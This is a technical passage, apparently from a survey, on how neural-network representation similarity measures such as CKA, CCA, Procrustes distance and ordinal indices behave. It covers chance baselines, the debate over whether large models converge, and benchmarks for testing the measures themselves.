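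For A and B, the only non-zero entry of XᵀY pairs x1 with x1 and equals 4, so the numerator is 16. XᵀX has the entries 4 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ‖XᵀX‖ is √(16 + 1296) = √1312, and the other two networks give the same value. The CKA of A and B is therefore 16/1312 = 1/82, or about 0.01, although they always agree. For A and C, the only non-zero entry pairs 3·x2 with 3·x2 and equals 36. Their CKA is 1296/1312 = 81/82, or about 0.99, although they agree only half the time.

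The variances along the patterns x1, x2 and x1·x2 are (1, 9, 0) for layer A, (1, 0, 9) for B and (0, 9, 1) for C. Because the three patterns are uncorrelated, the CKA between two layers is the cosine of the angle between their lists of variances. Each shared pattern adds the product of its variances in the two layers to the numerator, so a pattern with nine times the variance in both counts 81 times as much. The formula doesn't include readout weights, so a high-variance unit can dominate the result even if the output doesn't depend on it.

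Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Centered Kernel Distance* that RSA based on squared distances compares the same quantities as CKA if the researcher first centres both the rows and the columns of each distance table.

Duplicating a unit also changes CKA. If we replace A's first unit with nine copies, each with a ninth of the original readout weight, the list of variances becomes (9, 9, 0). The CKA between this network and the original A is 90/√(82 × 162), or about 0.78, even though both output x1 on every input. (A single extra copy lowers it only to 0.994.) If we do the same to B, the CKA between the two enlarged networks rises from 1/82 to 81/162, or one half. CCA does not change, because the copies add no new pattern.

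### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

P(X, Y) = min over R of ‖X − YR‖,

where R is any rotation or reflection. If the layers have different numbers of units, the researcher adds columns of zeros to the narrower one. A distance of 0 means that the layers have exactly the same shape and size. Any other difference counts, including a change of overall scale unless the researcher first gives both layers the same size.

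For A and C, the best rotation lines up the large x2 units but leaves the mismatch between x1 and x1·x2, so the squared Procrustes distance is 4 + 4 = 8. For A and B, it lines up the x1 units but not the large units, so the squared distance is 36 + 36 = 72. Procrustes distance discounts small patterns less than CKA does, because the overlap it uses is proportional to the variance of the shared pattern rather than to the variance squared. After the layers are scaled to equal size, this overlap is 0.1 for A and B and 0.9 for A and C.

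| | A and B | A and C | Changes that leave the score unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 100% | 50% | any change that preserves the answers |
| RSA, squared distances | −0.66 | 0.98 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Mean CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 | any invertible linear transformation |
| SVCCA, 80% cutoff | 0 | 1 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.25 | 0.75 | reordering of units, uniform scaling |
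| Linear CKA | 0.01 | 0.99 | rotation, uniform scaling |
| Procrustes distance (0 = same) | 8.5 | 2.8 | rotation |

None of the representational measures puts A closer to B than to C.

### What a readout could extract

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) proved in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA equals an average agreement between the best linear readouts of the two layers, so it does measure something of interest.

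Their argument starts with a target z, a list of numbers with one entry per input, such as +1 for each photograph of a cat and −1 for each photograph of a dog. A linear readout Xw tries to reproduce the target. Harvey and colleagues choose the weights w that maximise

(1/n)·zᵀXw − ½·wᵀGw.

The first term rewards a readout for following the target, and the second is a penalty that depends on the matrix G. The best weights are w* = (1/n)·G⁻¹Xᵀz, and the same method gives weights v* for the other layer. The agreement between the two readouts is the sum of their products over all inputs, zᵀK_X K_Y z, where K_X = (1/n)·XG⁻¹Xᵀ.

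The last step is to average over many targets, which gives the trace of K_X K_Y if the targets satisfy E[zzᵀ] = I. When the penalty applies only to the size of the weights, normalising this average by the same quantity computed for each layer with itself gives exactly linear CKA. When the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output, the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. The two measures treat stretching differently because a large pattern needs only small weights to read out, which gives it an advantage under a penalty on weights but not under a penalty on output.

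The condition E[zzᵀ] = I means that the target has the same variance on every input and that its values on different inputs are uncorrelated. Few real tasks are like this. For example, two nearly identical photographs usually have the same label, but CKA's average includes many targets whose values on the two photographs are unrelated. Harvey and colleagues suggest that a fixed set of targets may suit some comparisons better.

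In the toy networks, which hidden layers look similar depends on the target being read out. With a penalty on weights, the best readout of x1 is the same from A and B, and zero from C. The best readout of x2 is large from A and C, and zero from B. CKA gives x1, x2 and x1·x2 equal weight in its average, and the large readouts of x2 dominate it. But A and B agree completely on the target that A outputs.

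Harvey and colleagues also proved that a small Procrustes distance, after suitable normalisation, guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse holds only if the layers' differences are concentrated in a few dimensions. Layers whose differences are spread over many dimensions can be far apart in Procrustes distance and still support similar readouts, so Procrustes distance is the stricter measure in this sense. The team considers it an open question what would make either measure better.

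The proof therefore justifies a claim about what a linear readout could extract from two layers, averaged over a broad range of tasks, but not about what the rest of the network actually extracts. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite recurrent networks of different designs that solved a task with similar dynamics but had differently shaped representations.

### Why a raw score needs a baseline

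A CKA of 0.6 means little unless we know what unrelated layers would score. If two layers are unrelated, the entries of XᵀY average out to zero, but CKA squares them, and the squares don't cancel because they are never negative. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculated in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that, for independent layers with d_x and d_y uncorrelated units of variance 1, the squared entries of the covariance table add up to d_x·d_y/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs. The chance level of CKA therefore rises with the number of units and falls with the number of inputs.

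Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for what happens when someone shuffles the rows of one table, so that each input's activity in one network sits next to a random input's activity in the other. The average CKA over all shuffles is

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (n − 1).

PR, the participation ratio, estimates how many dimensions a layer effectively uses. It equals the number of units if they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. For two layers of pure noise with d units each and n inputs, the formula gives roughly d/(n + d), which is about 0.95 for 4,096 units and 200 inputs. Trained layers usually have far fewer effective dimensions than units, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) raises the issue for "fingerprinting", which tries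 to establish whether one language model derives from another, and notes that one such method computes CKA from only 200 inputs.

A CKA of 81/82, about 0.99, can arise by chance. The four rows of C can be ordered in 24 ways, and 8 of those orders give a CKA with A of at least 81/82. The average over all 24 is 0.41. This does not matter for the toy networks, because they have only four possible inputs. If the four inputs were a sample from a larger set, a score this high would not be evidence of similarity.

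Xiong and colleagues trace the bias to two kinds of coincidence. The usual formula compares every input with every other input, including itself, and these self-comparisons are always large. When the recorded units are only a sample, as in the brain, the same thing happens with units. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator can remove the bias from CKA or from squared Procrustes distance entirely. A related quantity, the squared centered kernel distance, does have an unbiased estimator. It uses the same ingredients as CKA but subtracts where CKA divides:

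CKD² = ⟨k, k⟩ + ⟨h, h⟩ − 2⟨k, h⟩,

where k and h are the centred tables of similarities between inputs in the two systems, and ⟨ , ⟩ averages their products over pairs of inputs.

The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y for M inputs and N_X and N_Y sampled units. This rate does not depend on the number of dimensions of the input space, so comparing two systems on natural images need not take a huge number of images. Extra inputs stop helping once the number of recorded units limits the estimate. Xiong and colleagues chose this distance because its errors are tractable, and they do not recommend it over other measures in general.

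Replacing each of CKA's three ingredients with an unbiased estimate partly corrects its bias. The ratio of unbiased estimates is still biased in general, but Shi and colleagues show that this "debiased" CKA averages exactly zero over shuffles. Its typical size under shuffling is √(2/(n(n − 3))), about 0.007 for 200 inputs. In the tests in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, debiasing removed most of the apparent similarity between unrelated random layers.

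Gröger and colleagues proposed a correction that works for any measure. They compute the score on the correctly paired inputs, shuffle the rows of one table, compute the score again, and repeat the shuffling a few hundred times. The threshold τ is the value that only 5% of the scores exceed. The calibrated score is

max( (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0 ),

where s is the original score and s_max is the highest possible one, usually 1. A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5, and about 0.56 if the threshold is 0.1.

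When researchers compare whole models, they often score every layer of one against every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all the layers of one model at once and taking the highest score again, so that the threshold accounts for the number of pairs.

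### Do large models converge?

This correction set off a dispute about one of the field's best-known claims, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed in 2024 that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when the networks are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Their main evidence came from neighbour overlap. For each of many captioned images, they found the k nearest other images in a vision model's layer and the k nearest other captions in a language model's layer, and counted how many of those captions belonged to those images. The overlap was larger for more capable language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes them as seeing only "a very weak trend" with CKA.

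Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, CKA rose steadily with the capability of the language model, with a correlation of 0.86. Correlation measures how regular a trend is, so a small but regular rise fits both reports. Calibration lowered the correlation to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The chance level of overlap for k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), whatever the size of the model, which is about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

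The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is the claim that models converge on local neighbourhoods, meaning which inputs lie near which. The study that proposed it found little evidence of convergence in overall geometry. The hypothesis also excludes local distances, because a version of CKA that registers only short distances showed no alignment after calibration.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and doesn't depend on exact distances, while CKA is global and does. They added a global measure that doesn't depend on exact distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and then counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, tree overlap rose with model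 size much as neighbour overlap did.

A further test also required shared links to have similar lengths. Under a lenient requirement, the local measure kept 86% of its original value and the global measure kept 83%. Under a much stricter one, both kept less than 6%, and the trend with model size flattened. These results suggest that the models group inputs similarly, but that the distances between inputs are much less similar across models, at both the local and global scales.

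Shi and colleagues dispute part of both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 1) and adds little evidence of global agreement.

Shi and colleagues object to how Gröger and colleagues correct for chance. The chance level of CKA is highest in the layer with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layer where two models match best. When researchers calibrate a maximum over layers, that one layer can set the threshold for the whole comparison. If the best raw score rises from 0.50 to 0.55 between a small model and a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the calibrated score falls from 0.375 to 0.25. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation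 between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed depth, either halfway through the language models or at their last layer, the trend kept its original direction.

A correction is weak evidence against convergence if it reverses a trend when researchers search over layers but preserves the trend when they fix the layer in advance. Such a result does not establish convergence either, and Shi and colleagues leave the question of global convergence open. They also give one reason why CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even when neither is in error. If one model's distances are a distorted version of the other's but keep the same order, every neighbour list stays the same, but CKA can still drop, in extreme cases almost to zero.

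One weakness of neighbour overlap is that it depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger sets if the number of neighbours, k, stays fixed, and inferred that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the nearest 1%, while ten out of a million are the nearest 0.001%, so overlap requires much finer agreement. When they increased k in proportion to the test set, overlap stayed nearly stable in the models they tested.

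The finding that has held up best is that more capable models agree more about which inputs are neighbours, counting about the nearest 1% of inputs as neighbours. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found the trend in newer models too, provided the captions were clean and informative. Agreement between a vision model and a language model remained well below agreement between two models of the same kind.

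None of this shows that the models compute the same thing. In the toy networks, every input has the same nearest neighbour in A as in C, but a different one in B.

### Measures that use only the order of distances

Neighbour overlap uses only the order of distances, but it covers one neighbourhood size at a time. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, proposed two indices that use the order at every scale. The triplet similarity index (TSI) draws three inputs at random and compares the distances from the first to each of the other two. The quadruplet index (QSI) draws four and compares the distances within two separate pairs. Each score is the share of comparisons in which the same pair is closer together in both layers.

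With TSI and QSI, unrelated layers agree half the time, apart from ties, so the chance level is 0.5 for any number of inputs or units. In tests on independent random data, TSI and QSI stayed at about 0.5, while CKA, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 as the numbers of inputs and dimensions changed, so some settings made unrelated data look nearly identical.

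The indices also resist outliers. When Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of the points in one copy of a data set, CKA fell close to zero if the displacement was large enough. TSI cannot fall below about 0.94 in that case, because about 94% of random triplets contain no displaced point. Estimating TSI also takes little computation, since about 18,000 random triplets give an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, regardless of the data set's size.

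TSI and QSI can disagree. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, D and D + 2, with D very large, and the last one moves to D + 1. The order of the other points by distance from each point stays the same, so TSI is 1. But the distances within the two close pairs, which were 1 and 2, are now equal, and QSI drops to 1/3.

Soares and colleagues also compared image and text representations in three sizes of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. TSI and QSI rose with each increase in size and accuracy, but CKA fell from the medium to the large model. Soares and colleagues link this drop to the large model's wider layers. That explanation is incomplete, because the bias described above would raise a wider model's score.

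Using ranks does not solve the problem of idle units. TSI is 0 between A and B but 2/3 between A and C, because the large unit determines which inputs are close.

### The effect of training data

Representations can also differ because the networks were trained on different data. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same noisy source. Their measure, again based on ranks, is high if an input's nearest neighbour in one layer is also likely to be close to it in the other.

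For two-layer linear networks they derived a formula. Let S be the ratio of signal to noise in the training data, and let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions. The correlation between what the two networks' hidden layers represent is

ρ = S / (S + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1,

ρ = αS / (S + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1,

and their similarity measure rises with ρ. With S = 5, the correlation is 0.83 when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, 0.33 when there are only 10% more, and 0.36 when there are half as many. It falls to zero when the two numbers are equal. This is the interpolation threshold, where the network has just enough freedom to fit its training data exactly, noise included, and the two networks have fitted different noise.

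In ReLU networks and in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with some deliberately wrong labels, cleaner data made hidden layers more alike. Similarity was lowest near the interpolation threshold, although it did not fall to zero in the ReLU networks. Greater similarity did not always go with better performance. With plenty of training data, linear networks trained at different noise levels had the same test error but differed in how closely their hidden layers matched. A low score between two trained networks may therefore reflect noise in their training data, even if both were learning the same rule.

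## How is a similarity measure itself tested?

Similarity measures rank the same pairs of networks differently, so anyone who uses one has to decide whether to trust it. The true similarity of two layers is usually unknown, but a few cases have an undisputed answer. For example, two tables of unrelated random numbers should count as unrelated. Uncorrected CKA can fail even this test, as *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also warns. For trained networks, researchers test measures indirectly. They damage a layer and check whether the score changes, try to change the score while keeping the network's answers fixed, or collect many networks with known differences and check whether the scores reflect them.

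### Sensitivity and specificity

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, borrowed two requirements from statistics. A measure should be sensitive, reacting to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, ignoring other changes. They tested projection-weighted CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance, mainly on BERT, a language model whose standard version has 12 hidden layers.

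The test of specificity used five pairs of BERT models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Layer 7 of one model should be closer to layer 7 of its twin than to distant layers of its own model. Projection-weighted CCA instead placed the twin's layer 7 further away than any other layer of the same model. CKA did better, placing the twin's layer 7 closer than the model's own layers 4 and 10. Procrustes distance could tell layers apart only when they were four or five layers apart.

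To test sensitivity, researchers deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activity as input, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted the damage as detected once the measured distance between the damaged and intact layers exceeded the distance between two models with different seeds.

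| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing gives 50%, so by the time CKA registered the damage, the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

CKA gives so much weight to high-variance directions that deleting smaller ones can have little effect on it. Suppose a layer's activity varies along four uncorrelated directions with standard deviations of 10, 3, 3 and 3, and someone deletes the three small ones. They hold 21% of the variance, but the CKA between the layers before and after is still 0.988. Procrustes distance discounts small directions less. With both layers scaled to equal size, its square is 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 2.

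Both tests rest on intuition, and Ding and colleagues found that the first intuition was partly wrong, because changing the seed can change what a network does. They therefore built a set of benchmarks, each from a collection of networks that varied in some respect. They took the best performer as a reference and recorded how far every other network was from it in performance and in hidden activity. A similarity measure's score is the rank correlation between these two sets of distances.

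| What varied (language models) | Performance | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer depth | Probe on film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentence pairs on which a word-overlap rule fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
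| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Sentence pairs with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was never the worst of the three measures on language, and Ding and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent. Its average over all the language benchmarks was only slightly higher, at 0.58 against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for projection-weighted CCA, and it was level with CKA on image networks. In a later study, described in the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, neurons were deleted from image networks, and Procrustes distance and CKA both tracked the loss of performance better than CCA measures did.

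The 100 models in the third row had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on the hard pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Distances computed only from the ordinary pairs still predicted part of the difference on the hard ones. Some of the sensitivity to seeds that looked like a fault in the first test therefore reflected a real difference between models. No measure did well in the last two rows, which Ding and colleagues left as a challenge for later work.

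### Moving the score on purpose

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out what happens to CKA when someone copies a layer and moves some of the inputs' activity a long way in one direction. Let S be the set of inputs that stay in place, and ρ their share of the total. As the distance grows, the CKA between the original layer and the altered copy approaches

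(ρ / (1 − ρ)) · (‖mean activity of S‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) · √PR,

where x is the centred activity for one input and PR is the participation ratio, the layer's effective number of dimensions. If the next layer's weights ignore the direction of the move, nothing downstream changes.

Adding a third unit to network A from the toy example shows the effect. The unit has a readout weight of zero, so the network still outputs x1. Its activity is huge on the two inputs where x1 is −1 and zero on the others. Half of the inputs stay in place, so the first factor is 1. Their mean activity is (1, 0), the average squared length is 10, and PR is 100/82. The CKA between A and its altered copy therefore falls towards 0.11 as the third unit's activity grows.

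Moving a single input is enough. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 25 effective dimensions, the formula gives a limit of about 0.0005 when one input of average size moves, although the other 9,999 keep their positions relative to one another.

Davari and colleagues tested centered kernel alignment (CKA) on a network trained to classify the CIFAR-10 photographs. In its last hidden layer, they moved the representations of one class of images away from the rest without crossing any boundary between classes. CKA between the original and altered versions soon dropped to almost zero, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly in both. Moving a single image also lowered CKA, but the image had to move much farther.

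They also retrained whole networks to produce chosen CKA scores. The training objective kept the outputs close to those of the original network while moving the grid of CKA scores between all pairs of layers toward a target grid. Accuracy was 85.9% for the original network, 85.5% after every score was pushed up, and 85.4% after every score was pushed down. They also produced grids that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3% each time. In a separate experiment, they gave wide networks the grid of a narrow one, which removed a pattern that earlier researchers had used to draw conclusions about wide networks. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

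Davari and colleagues did not specify how the optimiser should change the scores. When they plotted the last hidden layer of one retrained network, a group of images from one class had moved far away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

Noise that the output ignores also lowers CKA. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) compares a layer with k dimensions to a copy with many added units of strong random noise. On P inputs, the CKA between them is at most about √(k/P), which is 0.1 for 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) inserted a linear map into a trained model and trained the map to lower CKA while keeping the model accurate. CKA fell below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, pairs of separately trained ResNets, a common type of image network,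 had an average CKA of 0.92 after a fitted map aligned their layers.

The score can also stay high while the outputs diverge. Yellapragada (2020), in *Are the proposed similarity metrics also a measure of functional similarity?*, built two classifiers of cats and dogs on the same frozen image network, one trained on the true labels and the other on reversed labels. CKA between their shared features was 0.99, while the rank correlation between their outputs was −0.95. This is expected because only the readouts differed. In a more ordinary comparison of trained networks of seven designs, CKA had a correlation of −0.75 with the divergence between outputs. Higher CKA clearly tended to go with lower divergence, but many pairs with the same CKA had quite different output divergences.

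These experiments prove that neither CKA nor behaviour determines the other, but they do not prove that CKA was wrong about the hidden layers. The retrained networks did have different hidden activity, and they may also have computed their answers somewhat differently, since Davari and colleagues held only the outputs steady. The researchers say they do not mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may never arise in many applications. They urge most caution where nobody controls how a model was made, as with publicly available pretrained models. That includes fingerprinting, because someone who wanted to hide a model's origin could retrain it to lower its score.

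### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran the largest comparison of similarity measures. They applied six tests to 24 measures, using 14 network designs and seven data sets of images, text and graphs (data made of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of the tests check the measures against the networks' predictions. The other four check them against differences that the researchers created in training, or against the order of the layers.

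| Test | What the researchers compared | Result expected of a good measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | Networks that differ only in seed | Lower similarity where accuracies are further apart |
| Output difference | The same networks | Lower similarity where individual predictions differ more |
| Shuffled labels | Groups trained with between 0 and 100% random labels | Higher similarity within a group than between groups |
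| Shortcuts | Groups trained with a planted clue to the label, more reliable for some groups than for others | Higher similarity within a group than between groups |
| Augmentation | Groups trained on inputs altered to different degrees | Higher similarity within a group than between groups |
| Layer order | Layers of a single network | Higher similarity between layers that are closer together |

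No measure ranked first throughout. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first on language, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs. Jaccard similarity, a form of neighbour overlap that researchers rarely use on images, ranked first there. Procrustes distance was always in the top half. Results also varied between tests. Projection-weighted CCA ordered the layers of BERT perfectly but scored only 0.11 on those of a small ResNet. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose a measure to suit the task, and that many currently choose one without much justification.

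Newer measures have raised some of the top scores. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, compare several layers of each network at once, using a method called diffusion geometry. They start from a layer's centred table K of similarities between N inputs and turn it into the probabilities of a random walk from input to input:

P = 1/N + α·K,

where 1/N is added to every entry and α is small enough to keep all the entries from going negative. A step is likelier between inputs that the layer treats as alike. Multiplying the tables of several layers gives a walk that takes one step in each layer, and a measure called AD-CKA applies the CKA formula to the combined tables of two networks.

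Centring removes the constant part of each table, so AD-CKA amounts to CKA on the product of the original tables. This makes the idle-unit problem worse. If networks A and B each had two layers with the activity given earlier, the product would square the variances, and the score would fall from 1/82 to 1/6562, even though A and B always give the same output.

The table below gives the results for eight of the prediction-based comparisons. Higher scores are better, and a score of 1 would mean that similarity always falls as the difference in accuracy or outputs grows.

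| Compared with | Network and data | CKA | Procrustes | Best of the 24 ReSi measures | AD-CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | BERT, film reviews | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy | BERT, sentence pairs | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | −0.09 |
| Accuracy | ResNet18, photographs | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy | VGG11, photographs | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
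| Accuracy | ViT-B/32, photographs | −0.26 | 0.07 | 0.47 | −0.26 |
| Outputs | SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Outputs | SmolLM2, sentence pairs | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.66 | −0.31 |

SmolLM2 is a language model, and ResNet18, VGG11 and ViT-B/32 are image networks. The best ReSi score in each of the eight rows belongs to a different measure. AD-CKA beats that score in four rows and does badly in most of the others. A related measure based on distances scored 0.74 on outputs for SmolLM2 on film reviews, the highest score in that comparison. Khandait and Gerken describe their results on graphs as mixed.

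Many of these correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. Each comparison typically uses ten networks, or 45 pairs, so a correlation below about 0.3 is not statistically significant. The pairs also share networks, so they provide less information than 45 independent pairs would. When 24 measures are compared, the best could reach 0.3 by chance.

AD-CKA also had an advantage over the older measures, because Khandait and Gerken chose which layers it combined for each test and each network design. For BERT, they used five layers spread over the network to predict accuracy, but only the last two to predict outputs. They say they chose what worked best, so some of the gain may come from fitting the choice to the test. Their result on Ding and colleagues' challenge is less open to this problem, because they combined all eight layers. For antonyms, the correlation rose from 0.24 with the best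 older measure to 0.41. For numbers, it rose from 0.12 to 0.20, which is still weak.

### Output agreement returns as the standard

The prediction-based tests are partly circular. Researchers compare hidden layers because two networks can produce the same outputs in different ways, but then they judge the similarity measure by how well it tracks outputs. Someone could get a perfect score on ReSi's output-difference test by ignoring the hidden layers and comparing the outputs directly.

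A measure that correctly detects different mechanisms could do badly on such a test. Suppose four networks check whether a list is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. S1 and S2 sort the list, while C1 and C2 count duplicates. S1 and C1 happen to make the same few mistakes, and so do S2 and C2.

| Pair | Mechanism | Output disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| S1 and S2 | same | 2% |
| C1 and C2 | same | 2% |
| S1 and C1 | different | 0% |
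| S2 and C2 | different | 0% |
| S1 and C2 | different | 2% |
| S2 and C1 | different | 2% |

A perfect detector of mechanisms would give a distance of 0 to the first two pairs and 1 to the other four. Those distances have a correlation of −0.5 with the output disagreements, so the detector would score worse than a measure that gave random scores. A correct measure can also be penalized when the hidden layers are the same. CKA correctly showed that Yellapragada's two classifiers had the same features, but a test based on outputs would count this result as an error. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that a test based on predictions can't show whether a difference comes from the hidden layer or from the classifier on top of it.

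Comparing hidden layers can still be useful if it predicts behaviour that nobody has tested. Ding and colleagues argue this, and their results on hard sentence pairs support it, because distances measured on ordinary inputs predicted accuracy on these unusual ones. This test is less circular than one in which the measure only reproduces a comparison of outputs on the same inputs. But it still judges the measure by behaviour, so two different mechanisms that behaved alike on both the ordinary inputs and the hard pairs would count as the same.

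The problem can also affect methods that treat similarity scores as the truth. In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) train a network to predict CKA and several other scores from the weights of two models. A predictor trained on these scores will reproduce their flaws, however accurate it becomes. They note that rescaling a hidden layer can change the scores even when the outputs stay the same.

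### How far tests by design avoid the circle

Design-based tests take their standard from how researchers trained the networks or from the order of the layers, not from outputs. Supporters can make this point in reply, but it helps less in some tests than in others.

The shortcut test seems closest to a test of mechanism, because the researchers know which clue each group of networks had a chance to learn. They compare the groups on inputs where the planted clue is random. On those inputs, a network that follows the clue gives different answers from one that uses the content, so comparing outputs would also separate the groups. Klabunde and colleagues also checked the networks' performance to confirm that the groups had learned what they were meant to. The test therefore shows whether a measure can find a difference in mechanism that is already visible in the outputs. Even this can be hard.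 For BERT on film reviews, CKA scored 0.38 and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64, where 1 is perfect separation. Khandait and Gerken's measures scored between 0.96 and 1, but so did a version of CKA with a different similarity function.

The shuffled-labels test assumes that networks trained on random labels resemble one another more than they resemble networks trained on true labels. This may be false, as Morcos and colleagues had found no such resemblance among networks that memorised random labels. A low score could therefore mean that the measure missed a similarity or that there was none. Every test that uses groups has a related problem, because two networks with the same training can still learn different mechanisms, as the small parity networks that used two, three or four units may have done. A measure that detected this difference would score lower.

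The augmentation test has the advantage of comparing the groups on unaltered inputs, where the networks may give much the same answers even if they differ in how well they handle altered ones. The layer-order test doesn't use outputs, since it compares layers within one network. But it checks only whether a measure tracks depth, and a measure could do that perfectly without being able to tell a sorting network from a counting one.

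Klabunde and colleagues concede that two networks with identical behaviour could differ in their internal process, which would distort the test scores. They suggest adding tests based on what interpretability research finds inside networks. The most direct test would use networks that give the same outputs by mechanisms someone has verified. Sun and Toneva's 600 networks, built from six hand-written algorithms, come close to this. A measure that does well on such networks might still fail on networks that nobody designed, where mechanisms may be less tidy.

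### Networks whose correct match is known

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they rank artificial networks by how well they match brain recordings. On Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, networks of very different designs score almost the same. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested whether the usual methods could find the right answer if it were among the candidates. They replaced the brain with an artificial network and compared it with six candidates of different designs. One candidate had the same design as the target and was trained the same way from a different seed, except in one case, where it was an exact copy.

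The first method was linear regression, which predicts each target unit from a weighted sum of the candidate's units. The right design scored highest for most layers, but a wrong design scored higher for several layers of three targets. In one case, the method matched ResNet18, which only passes information forward, with CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist who made that mistake about a brain would conclude that it used feedback when it did not.

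The right design always had the highest CKA score, but some wrong designs scored nearly as high, even when the right candidate was an exact copy of the target. One reason is that Han and colleagues recorded only 3,000 units from each target layer, to imitate the limits of brain recordings. When they included every unit, the right design scored much higher than the wrong ones.

The choice of images also mattered. Han and colleagues measured how clearly the right candidate stood out with an identifiability index,

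(score of the right design − average score of the others) / (score of the right design + average score of the others).

If the right design scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is about 0.14. With both methods, the index was higher for photographs and realistic synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had at least 3,000, so the small sample may explain part of the gap.

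This test is not circular, because the correct answer comes from the network's design rather than its outputs. But a shared design does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and finding an exact match is easier than deciding whether a system belongs to a broad type, which is what researchers usually want to know. Han and colleagues also removed the exact match and compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 14 transformers, which use attention. CKA could not reliably tell the two types apart in 7 of the 18 layers of a convolutional target or in 7 of the 24 layers of a transformer target. With regression, the candidate AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey brains at least as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, so even the right design might not have stood out by its score.

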